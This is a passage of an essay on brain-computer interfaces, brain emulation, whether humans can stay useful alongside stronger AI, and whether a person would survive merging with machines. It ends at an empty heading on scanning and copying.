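Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words per minute. Before the implant he managed fewer than seven, whether he typed with a head-controlled mouse or relied on people trained to understand him. He rated 53% of the sentences as completely correct at once, fixed another 13% on the screen, and considered 26% mostly correct. He uses the system to talk to his family, write emails and do his job. A carer has to spend about 20 minutes each day connecting cables to sockets fixed to his skull, and the computers fill a cart that can't leave the house. Card and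 colleagues caution that he is only one person and others may not do as well.

Neuralink's N1 has no cables through the skin. On 28 October 2026 the company announced that a participant in its speech trial, VOICE, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, as IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports. Huxiu sets this beside earlier university results:

| Team | Words per minute | Word errors | Basis |
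|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | One participant |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | About 25% | One participant, about 1,000-word vocabulary |
| UC Davis, 2026, voiced attempts | 31 | Under 1% | The man with ALS, repeating set sentences |
| UC Davis, 2026, silent attempts | 50 | 3.5% | The same man and task |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | One participant's first week |

Neuralink has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was repeating set sentences. Either way, it is an impressive result for a first week. The gain in accuracy since 2023 is more important, because a listener can follow slow speech but not speech with every fourth word wrong.

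People speak at roughly 150 words per minute in ordinary conversation, and a fast typist reaches 120. A healthy person who used the best available implant instead of their voice and hands would communicate more slowly.

### Trials and rival devices

US regulators have allowed Neuralink to begin a trial called LINK, according to Silverman's November 2026 *Newsweek* report, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company calls it the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the large, late-stage study a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. More than 30 people have received Neuralink implants. The company has not announced how many will take part in LINK or how long it will last, and success would not automatically lead to approval.

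VOICE will enrol about six people. Its main measure is how many problems the device or the surgery causes in the first year, and its secondary measure is how well the participants speak. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported in 2024 that 80 to 85% of the electrodes had malfunctioned in Neuralink's first patient, and that only about 400 of 1,024 were giving signals in the second.

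Neuralink also showed a participant steering a powered wheelchair by thought in July 2026, and it has begun a study, CONVOY, on controlling a robotic arm, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026). In a separate trial at Mass General Brigham and Brown University, two paralysed people typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*.

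Rival companies' implants differ mainly in how close they sit to the neurons. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes into the cortex. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, which avoids piercing the tissue but blurs the signals of individual neurons together. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), who work on Paradromics' implant, report in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* that it delivers more than 200 bits per second. They estimate that surface electrodes can deliver about 10 and devices in blood vessels about 1. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* reports that a surface implant reached 4.15 bits per second on a grid of 255 targets.

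Paradromics' figure of 200 bits per second can't be compared directly with Neuralink's 11.32, because the two measure different things. Paradromics played sequences of tones to sheep and calculated how much information its implant's recordings contained about which tones the animals had heard. The test shows that the implant can capture a lot of information from the brain, which is useful for decoding speech quickly. But the sheep didn't have to decide anything to hear the tones, so the test doesn't show that a person could send 200 bits of deliberate instructions per second.

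Precision's researchers think the main obstacle is a lack of data. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that they have combined recordings from 70 patients at twelve medical centres into an atlas of the human nervous system. They call its coverage "functionally complete", meaning that it samples the brain's main functions but not all of its anatomy. If they are right, relatively few well-placed electrodes could reveal a great deal about what a person intends. Putting information into the brain is a different problem, which an atlas of recordings would only partly help solve.

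### Merge Labs' molecules and ultrasound

In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Investors normally provide seed funding before a company has a product. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and to avoid putting implants into brain tissue.

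Ultrasound passes through soft tissue, so a device outside the brain could reach deep regions and cover a much larger area than a few threads can. Existing ultrasound scanners detect neural activity indirectly, through the extra blood that flows to busy areas a second or more later. This signal is too slow and blurred to follow individual neurons. Gas vesicles, tiny hollow protein shells that reflect ultrasound, might provide a sharper one. One of the founders, Mikhail Shapiro, is known for his work on them. If the shells could be made to reflect sound differently whenever a neuron fired, a scanner might detect the firing directly. People would probably need gene therapy to make the proteins in their brains, which is a serious intervention even without cutting into the tissue.

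The skull also distorts sound, and many molecules move and react more slowly than neurons fire. One advocate of augmentation guessed in May 2026 that the technology was at least a decade away even with a lot of help from AI, and about thirty years away without it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises such help through "scientific foundation models", AI systems trained on scientific data, and says that AI will also interpret the noisy signals. It says Merge Labs' long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", but gives no date for a device and no results from tests in people.

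### Writing to the brain

The cursor and speech results above come from devices that record signals from the brain. Doctors have also used implants to send signals to the brain for decades. Cochlear implants have given more than a million people a sense of sound by stimulating the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulation reduces the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Stimulating the visual cortex makes blind people see spots of light. In a study published in 2021, a blind woman with about a hundred electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise simple shapes and some letters.

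Musk has much larger hopes for Blindsight, Neuralink's planned implant for the visual cortex. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*, he says it will "enable even those who are completely blind or have never seen to see". Even if it does, it will give the brain a sensation that the person then has to interpret, as a screen does for sighted people. Sutskever's proposal would need a device that delivered understanding instead.

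DJ Seo, the president of Neuralink, has suggested the link between the two halves of the brain as a rough guide to how large a connection a true merge might need. The halves work together so closely that a person normally feels like one mind, and the bundle of fibres that joins them contains some 200 to 300 million connections. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes, about 200,000 to 300,000 times fewer, and they only carry information out of the brain. Seo's comparison may overstate what is needed, since a useful link to an AI need not feel like the link between two halves of one brain.

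### Restoring a function and improving on health

Nobody has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person remember, reason or learn better. The trials don't include healthy people, because regulators and ethics committees have little reason to allow brain surgery on someone who doesn't need it.

The nearest evidence that implants could improve healthy people's memory comes from patients. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with people who already had electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment for epilepsy. They recorded the pattern of activity in each patient's hippocampus, a region essential for memory, when the patient remembered something correctly, and later stimulated the region with that pattern. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a fault that healthy people don't have.

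Stimulation through the scalp needs no surgery, so researchers have tested it on many healthy volunteers, with inconsistent results. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found that a single session of weak direct current had no reliable effect on thinking, though other researchers disputed how it combined the studies. Some later experiments with other forms of stimulation have found modest improvements in memory. None of these results comes close to the large gains that advocates of augmentation hope for.

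Neuralink's one claim that sounds like enhancement is that its record of 11.32 bits per second beats the scores of most people without motor impairments. That is a striking achievement for someone with paralysis, but it is within the normal human range, since the best players score higher with an ordinary mouse. The task, clicking squares, is also a very narrow skill. If augmentation means a lasting rise above the ordinary human range, none of these patients is augmented.

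Even a patient may sometimes do as well with an external device as with an implant. The man with ALS also used an eye tracker, a camera that follows his gaze. With large targets, he scored 2.59 bits per second with the eye tracker, compared with 1.67 in early tests of his neural cursor. With small targets, he scored 2.90 with the implant and only 0.80 with the eye tracker. The case for surgery is much weaker for a healthy person, who can also use hands and a voice.

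In May 2026 advocates of augmentation complained that companies were building prosthetics and that the market would not lead them to build anything else. A cursor or a speech decoder needs perhaps a thousand channels in a well-understood part of the brain, and software can do the rest. Adding channels makes the device more expensive, more likely to damage tissue and harder to get approved, without making it much more useful to the patient. Enhancement might need hundreds of millions of connections. Moving that much data would require optical cables, external power and probably liquid cooling, with pipes running out of the patient's head. Few patients would accept this, and regulators don't classify average intelligence as a medical condition.

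The companies can reply that their current work is a first step toward enhancement, since surgical robots, flexible electrodes and safe long-term implants would all be useful to a later device for healthy people. Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, already calls his implant "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI", and expects its users to control AI models with it. This is a good argument for devices that read brain signals, whose decoders and hardware are improving together. It is weaker for enhancement, because no current trial tests whether more connections make anyone think better, and a company could perfect a speech implant without learning how to build one that improves thinking.

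### Emulating a brain

Uploading would replace the brain with software, avoiding the problem of connecting it to a machine. Researchers have made more progress on mapping how neurons connect than on anything else uploading requires.

In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, signals spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions, so the wiring diagram alone explains a surprising amount. But the model left out hormones and learning, and gave all the neurons the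 same basic properties, so it does not reproduce what that particular fly had learned.

Researchers have mapped a small piece of mouse brain in detail and simulated a much larger area, but they have not yet done both together. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from data on many mice, so it behaves like a mouse cortex in general, whereas an upload would have to copy one individual.

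A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it in the same detail would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Software would then have to trace every fibre through the images. AI already does most of that tracing, and better AI should reduce the human checking that makes it expensive, but microscopes would still have to image every slice.

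Whether existing computers could run the emulation depends on how much detail it needs, which nobody yet knows. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2008 roadmap that emulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which the largest supercomputers can now manage. They estimated that it would take about 10²² to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, and 10²⁵ to include the chemistry too.

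The roundworm *C. elegans* gives some reason for caution about brain emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but decades later they still could not predict all its behaviour from the diagram. Images of dead tissue show where neurons touch, but they don't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another or how chemicals drifting through the brain change that effect. Researchers can measure these things in a living worm, one experiment at a time. To upload a person, they would have to infer them from a scan for trillions of connections, and they couldn't check the results against the living brain because the scan would have destroyed it.

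## Whether a human adds anything to a stronger AI

Suppose engineers overcame these obstacles and built an implant that joined a brain to a powerful AI. In a competitive economy, merging would preserve people's influence only if the human contributed something the AI couldn't do as well by itself.

### The bottleneck argument

Hugo de Garis thought a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that joining the two would be pointless. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said in June 2026 that "the substrate is wrong". Carl Shulman reasoned similarly in 2023 when he estimated that enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for only "a few weeks or months". He expected AI research to improve AI rapidly while human brains stayed much the same, so a cyborg would soon effectively be an AI system.

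Ray Kurzweil conceded much of this in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). Hawking had recommended connecting brains to computers so that AI would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil called the connection desirable and inevitable, but expected it to let people keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. He wrote that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the brain's, and that the biological part of a hybrid would end up "pretty trivial". He now forecasts that people will merge with AI in 2045, which by his 2001 estimate would keep them level with it for about five years.

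This doesn't worry Kurzweil, because he sees AI as a product of human intelligence and its progress as that of a single civilisation, both human and technological. That view may satisfy someone who mainly wants the civilisation to flourish, but it offers much less to someone who hoped merging would let them keep taking part in it.

The importance of the human's part depends on whether the AI could do it itself, not on how large it is. A rudder is a tiny fraction of a ship's weight, but the ship can't steer without it. niplav describes how the human's role might change over time, with the AI limiting what the two can do together while it is worse than the person at most of the work, and the person becoming the limit once the AI is better at most of it.

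### A slow part in a fast system

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much a whole task speeds up when only parts of it do. Adapted to a human and an AI who take turns, it is:

speed-up = 1 / (h/s + (1 − h)/a)

Here *h* is the share of the original working time that needs the human, *s* is how many times faster the human becomes, and *a* is how many times faster the AI does everything else.

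Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job used to take a person 100 hours. Five of those hours still need the person, and an AI does the rest 1,000 times faster, in just under six minutes. The job now takes about 5.1 hours, which is about 20 times faster. If an implant doubled the person's speed, the job would take about 2.6 hours, or about 38 times faster than the original 100. An AI that could do the whole job alone would finish in six minutes, 1,000 times faster. For the person and AI together to reach even half that speed, the person would have to work about 48 times faster than before.

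A better AI would hardly help this pair, because the person would still need five hours even if the AI did its share instantly. Each improvement in AI would therefore widen the gap between the pair and the AI alone.

The example assumes that the AI can do the last 5% of the job adequately. If it can't, it needs a human to finish the job, however slow the human is. The example also assumes that speed matters. A city planning a bridge to last a century can wait five hours for an engineer's judgement, but a trading firm or an air-defence unit may not be able to.

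Musk proposes speeding up communication between the person and the machine. Suppose that in the example the person spends one of the five hours reading and typing and the other four thinking. A perfect link would remove only the first hour, so the job would go about 24 times faster instead of 20. How much an implant could help therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from communication rather than thought.

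### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think the slowness of human output comes almost entirely from thought. Their paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates that output at about 10 bits per second, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, how hard someone strikes a key doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces about 120 words a minute, or two a second, and the average word has five characters. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the previous ones, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

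Slow fingers might explain the typist's rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before they act on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One champion studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorizing ones and zeros is about five bits per second.

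Some of the listed rates are higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, so ten bits per second is a rough order of magnitude. But the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so by any of these estimates people use very little of the information that reaches them.

Zheng and Meister think Musk has confused the number of thoughts he could have next with the number he can have at once, a mistake they call the "Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and it feels as though all of them are waiting to get out, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, and that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's cursor record is consistent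 with this, but the test involved clicking squares, which couldn't reveal a much faster stream of thought if there were one.

Critics object that the estimate leaves out unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), who covered the research for *The New York Times*, that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* makes a similar point about posture, although Angle, who wrote it, heads Paradromics and has a commercial interest in implants. These signals matter much less for contributing to an AI's plans than for designing a robotic leg, and Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

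The rate may also vary with effort. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, measured how people corrected their movements while following a target, and found that they processed more information per second when the task was harder. This is evidence against a fixed rate, but the rate could still have an upper limit.

These measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) treats this as an open question but doubts that such a stream could be orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Brains evolved to control bodies, and the rhythms of mammals' brains have stayed much the same while brain volume has grown several thousandfold. These facts lend some support to that doubt, but they don't measure how fast people think.

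Jiang has a better argument, about what counts as a person's own message. With more electrodes, an implant can record more brain activity and a decoder can extract more from it, including words the person is silently reading or has decided not to say. Sending these words would raise the data rate, but the person would not have said them. The interface can either wait for the person to confirm what they mean, which takes human time, or send its best guess, in which case the machine decides what the person meant.

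Human contributions can be important even at a low rate, because a few words can draw on a great deal of shared knowledge, but the rate limits how many separate contributions a person can make. *Leverage Laws* (2026), an analysis of how people work with AI agents, puts the natural limit on what people can tell an agent at about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech. It finds more room for improvement in what agents convey to people, since an agent can present its results in a good diagram instead of a page of prose. People would need a screen to benefit from this, but not surgery.

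At present the disadvantage of human slowness is partly hidden because people built so much of the world for themselves. Zheng and Meister give the example of roads, which suit drivers who think at 10 bits per second. Once people no longer drive, engineers could redesign roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, and people would be wise to stay off them.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines stronger than themselves. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers seem to have cancelled much of his advantage by catching both players' tactical mistakes.

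Between 2005 and 2008, online "freestyle" chess tournaments let people enter with any combination of humans and programs. Two American amateurs won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their success persuaded many people that skill at working with a machine could matter more than skill at chess. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a stronger program to compare 850 performances by the teams with 849 by computers of the same period. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the stronger program's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors. So people were probably still contributing something, though less than enthusiasts believed.

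Humans kept contributing longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), the American player Jon Edwards describes beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a prepared move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Other players and their programs had missed its strength. In the same year, a program playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best team of human and machine came third. Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers.

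Neural-network programs then removed most of what a human could still add in correspondence chess. Edwards became world correspondence champion with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error, and he reports that strong tournaments now often end without a win. In his championship, players drew all but three of the 119 games they properly contested, and two of those three wins came from one-move blunders. Before computers mattered, Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

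These draws don't prove that the humans are useless, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw. Once both sides play almost perfectly, even a brilliant partner can't improve the result. Science and business have no such limit, so a person might be able to keep improving excellent results for longer. But chess was also an unusually good test of the bottleneck argument, since the players had days to think and nobody lost money by waiting for them. Even so, within about fifteen years the best players went from being useful to struggling to find anything to add.

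### People and AI in experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments from other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These gave 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

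The average combined gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, they performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people judging reviews couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, so they replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

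The AI systems in these experiments are far behind today's, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, where human-AI combinations did better. The results are now mainly useful as history. They show that giving a person the final say can make the answer worse, and that this already happened when AI was much weaker.

Later medical studies found the same pattern with language models. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues gave doctors 302 difficult published cases. Doctors who used a Google model included the right diagnosis in their top ten 51.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for doctors who used a search engine and other ordinary resources. The model alone included it 59.1% of the time.

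Ordinary people made even less use of the model's ability. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 1,298 members of the public work through medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, partly because they left out important details and partly because they didn't act on good suggestions. A faster link might have reduced the omissions, but only if it could select the relevant details, because the users didn't know which ones mattered.

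There is also good evidence that humans can add something. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than both the doctors and the models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. A formula combined their answers, so no doctor could overrule a correct model on a hunch.

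A weaker partner can therefore improve a stronger one, but only in some cases. Imagine that an AI and a doctor disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, that both judge their own reliability correctly, and that their errors are independent. If the AI is 99% sure and the doctor 80% sure, the odds are 99 to 1 for the AI's diagnosis and 4 to 1 for the doctor's. Combining them leaves the AI about 96% likely to be right, so consulting the doctor doesn't change the diagnosis. If the AI is only 60% sure, the doctor is about 73% likely to be right. The human contributes when the AI is unsure and the human isn't, and such cases become rarer as the AI improves.

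### Software and research in 2026

People were still involved in most of the work at AI companies in late 2026. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, which is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict when AI writes code quickly but people remain part of most tasks.

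The figure is good evidence that people were still useful, since few companies have more reason or ability to do without them. It is less informative about how much they added, because a change that needed one sentence of direction counts the same as one that needed a week of an engineer's time. The remaining 12% of changes went through without such help.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended problems in AI research to test the common prediction that people will keep choosing what to investigate even after AI does the rest of the work. Either Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 experts. AI's efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since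 December 2025, a trend that would have put it level with the best experts around the middle of 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test an expert working with Opus 5.5, so that combination might have done even better. The problems they used were also self-contained. An engineer at a large company knows things that nobody has written down, such as which team depends on an old piece of code or what the company promised a customer, and that may be why DeepMind still needed people for most changes. If so, much of the engineers' advantage is access to information, and a company could give an AI that access without giving anyone an implant.

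In mathematics and theoretical computer science, people can now present results they had little part in finding. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did so because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public, and an author of each paper must explain it in a video. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

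The rules allow authors to use AI, and an author can pass the test by learning the proof after the AI has found it. The rules therefore protect human understanding of results, whether or not a human helped produce them. The committee evidently values that understanding even when it adds nothing to the proof.

### Holding the goals

Advocates of merging can accept nearly all of this and reply that the human half is there to decide what the AI is for and to consent to what it does, not to make it cleverer. Someone who hires an architect may know nothing about building and would only get in the way on the site, but the house is still for them and they decide how many bedrooms it has. It would be strange to call that client a bottleneck. On this view, a hybrid needs its human part to make the same kind of decisions, and a few bits per second would be enough to communicate them.

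This is the best answer to the bottleneck argument, because it doesn't depend on people staying better than AI at anything. It does require the person to understand the choice. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to show formally that an interface can't extend this ability very far. He assumes that any processing which determines whether consent is valid has to happen in the person's own brain. The machine can prepare information, but the brain can absorb it no faster than its own capacity Φ allows. If *g* is the amount of consenting a person can do, given their brain's capacity and the flow of information from the machine, then

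consent ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura's way out is to enlarge the brain with living tissue grown from stem cells, though he expects that adding more of it would put the person's identity at greater risk.

Kitamura's conclusion follows almost directly from his assumption, which a believer in Musk's third layer would reject. If the AI were part of the person, its processing would count as the person's. But then it would be hard to say what the biological part was consenting to, or how anyone could tell whether the agreement had come only from the machine. His assumption seems right for a person who wants a check on the AI, since a check has to be separate from what it checks.

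The limit matters less if the person has to decide only a few things. Setting an AI's goals for one hour a month would take so little time that a rival AI without an owner would gain almost nothing. But an owner who had to approve every action would be too slow to compete. At one minute per decision, a person could review 480 in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than one in 200 if the AI makes 100,000 a day. People can therefore keep a form of consent under competition that takes little time, but it leaves most decisions to the AI. Whether it gives them real control depends on whether the AI brings them the right questions and describes the options honestly, which is the difficulty Sutskever saw in the owner who only reads reports.

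The requirement for human consent could disappear even if it adds little burden. Owners will sometimes refuse a profitable plan, and those who never refuse will tend to grow richer than those who do. A design that left all long-term planning to the human would make the human's role hard to remove, but competitors could choose a different design.

A rule that binds every competitor would be more reliable. STOC can require that a human understand the proof because everyone who presents there must meet the same condition, although authors who dislike it can publish elsewhere. Hospitals likewise need patients' consent for surgery, so none can gain an advantage by operating faster without asking. These rules work because an institution outside the competition enforces them. They also work without implants, since a patient can sign a form and an author can record a video.

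## Whether a person survives merging

The brain is the slow part of a human-machine hybrid, and engineers could replace it. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". This is a problem for anyone who wants to merge in order to keep a place in a world run by AI. They benefit only if they survive the merger, and the more of their brain they give up, the harder it is to be sure that they would.

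### What it takes to go on existing

Whether someone survives is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates this from being alike with the example of two white billiard balls. They can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and if somebody paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Similarly, a soldier who comes home from a war "a different person" may have changed a great deal, but he is numerically the same person who left.

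On the bodily view, a person continues to exist only as long as their body does, or at least enough of their brain to be the brain of a living person. On the psychological view, a future person is you if their memories, beliefs and intentions come from yours in the right way. They don't have to remember your life directly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, an old woman has forgotten the library fine she paid as a student, but she remembers being a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered the fine. Most defenders of the psychological view would say this chain of overlapping memories is enough to make her the same person as the student.

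Parfit thought people cared too much about identity. *The Unimportance of Identity* compares people with nations. A nation's existence just consists in a group of people living together on some territory, so someone who knew everything those people did would know everything about the nation. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how a future person's body and mind were connected to their own could still ask "Will it be me?", but they would only be asking how to use a word. Parfit thought what people have reason to want is for someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with them, whether or not that person counts as them.

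In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), 44% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the psychological view of personal identity and 19% a biological one. Anyone deciding whether to merge would have to do so without an agreed answer to whether they would survive.

### Adding an implant

On the bodily view, a person clearly survives getting an implant that leaves the brain intact. A patient who moves a cursor by thought has the same brain as before, plus some electrodes, and that would still be true if the electrodes were connected to a superintelligence.

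The psychological view is less reassuring here, although it is generally the more favorable of the two to merging. If an implant replaced someone's memories and personality overnight, psychological continuity would break, and the person who woke up would be someone new in the same body. A device that changed someone just as much over thirty years would probably preserve continuity, because each year they would keep most of their beliefs and plans from the year before.

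The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that merging with AI could mean ending one's own existence. Turner and Schneider (2020) develop the argument in *Could You Merge With AI?* with an imaginary shop in 2045, which may soon sell a bundle of enhancements called Merge that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They argue that every customer has some essential properties, without which they would no longer exist. Knowingly giving one up would be "tantamount to suicide", however intelligent the resulting being was. Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential, so a customer can't be confident that Merge would preserve them. Schneider warns in an extract from her book, published in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing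 it.

This is a strong argument against buying Merge but a weaker one against buying a single chip. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines someone who keeps adding enhancements and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" But a woman whose tenth chip has left her with different tastes, friends and abilities may have changed enormously without dying. Most seventy-year-olds have changed about as much since they were seven. The change could still be a serious loss, and Parfit's approach suggests asking, before each purchase, how much of what the buyer now cares about would carry over.

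Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend devices that supplement healthy brain tissue over devices that replace it. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity, and they compare this to the counselling that many clinics require before a genetic test. The proposal is sensible, although explaining the dispute would not tell customers whether they would survive merging, whereas a genetic test does give them a result.

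### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers is much more optimistic about replacement. He imagines microscopic machines that each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place. Suppose they replace 1% of Dave's brain every month. That is more than 300 neurons a second, and after 100 months none of the original brain is left. It would be strange to deny that Dave is still Dave after the first month. If he also remains the same person through each later month, then he is still the original Dave after the hundredth, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.

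Someone who thinks Dave has died has to say when he died. They could pick the loss of a single neuron, but people lose neurons all the time and nobody thinks this kills them. If they say he died by degrees, Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in everyone's brain might then be killing them by degrees too. Chalmers thinks it very plausible that Dave survives.

Turner and Schneider answer that if the bodily view is right, eventually so little of the biological brain will remain that the person no longer exists. They don't need to say exactly when this happens, just as a man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald even though no single strand makes the difference. A bodily theorist can also distinguish ordinary turnover from what happens to Dave. A living brain builds new molecules into its own tissue, whereas an artificial neuron might be more like a false tooth,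 which does the work of a tooth without becoming part of the animal.

Parfit considers a ship that carpenters repair in harbour for fifty years, until none of the original wood is left. It is still the same ship, which seems to favour Chalmers, though the carpenters replaced wood with wood rather than with a different material. For people, Parfit imagines operations in which surgeons replace 30, 50 or 70% of someone's cells with exact duplicates. No experiment could find a borderline between survival and death, because the patient would wake up feeling like the original every time. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question of whether the person survives has no answer, and that someone who knew what the surgeons would do would already know the full truth about what would happen.

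Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over a few hours, minutes or seconds. The next step, to replacing the whole brain at once, is small but less secure than the others. In gradual replacement, the half-artificial brain goes on thinking and brings about its own next state, whereas in instant replacement a machine reads one brain and builds another. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends optimism about the gradual method on roughly these grounds.

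Gradual replacement is therefore the most promising way to leave biology behind, and Chalmers calls it the safest. It may be the last method developed, since it needs a working substitute for every neuron in a living brain. He accepts that it might not be available in his lifetime.

### Scanning and copying

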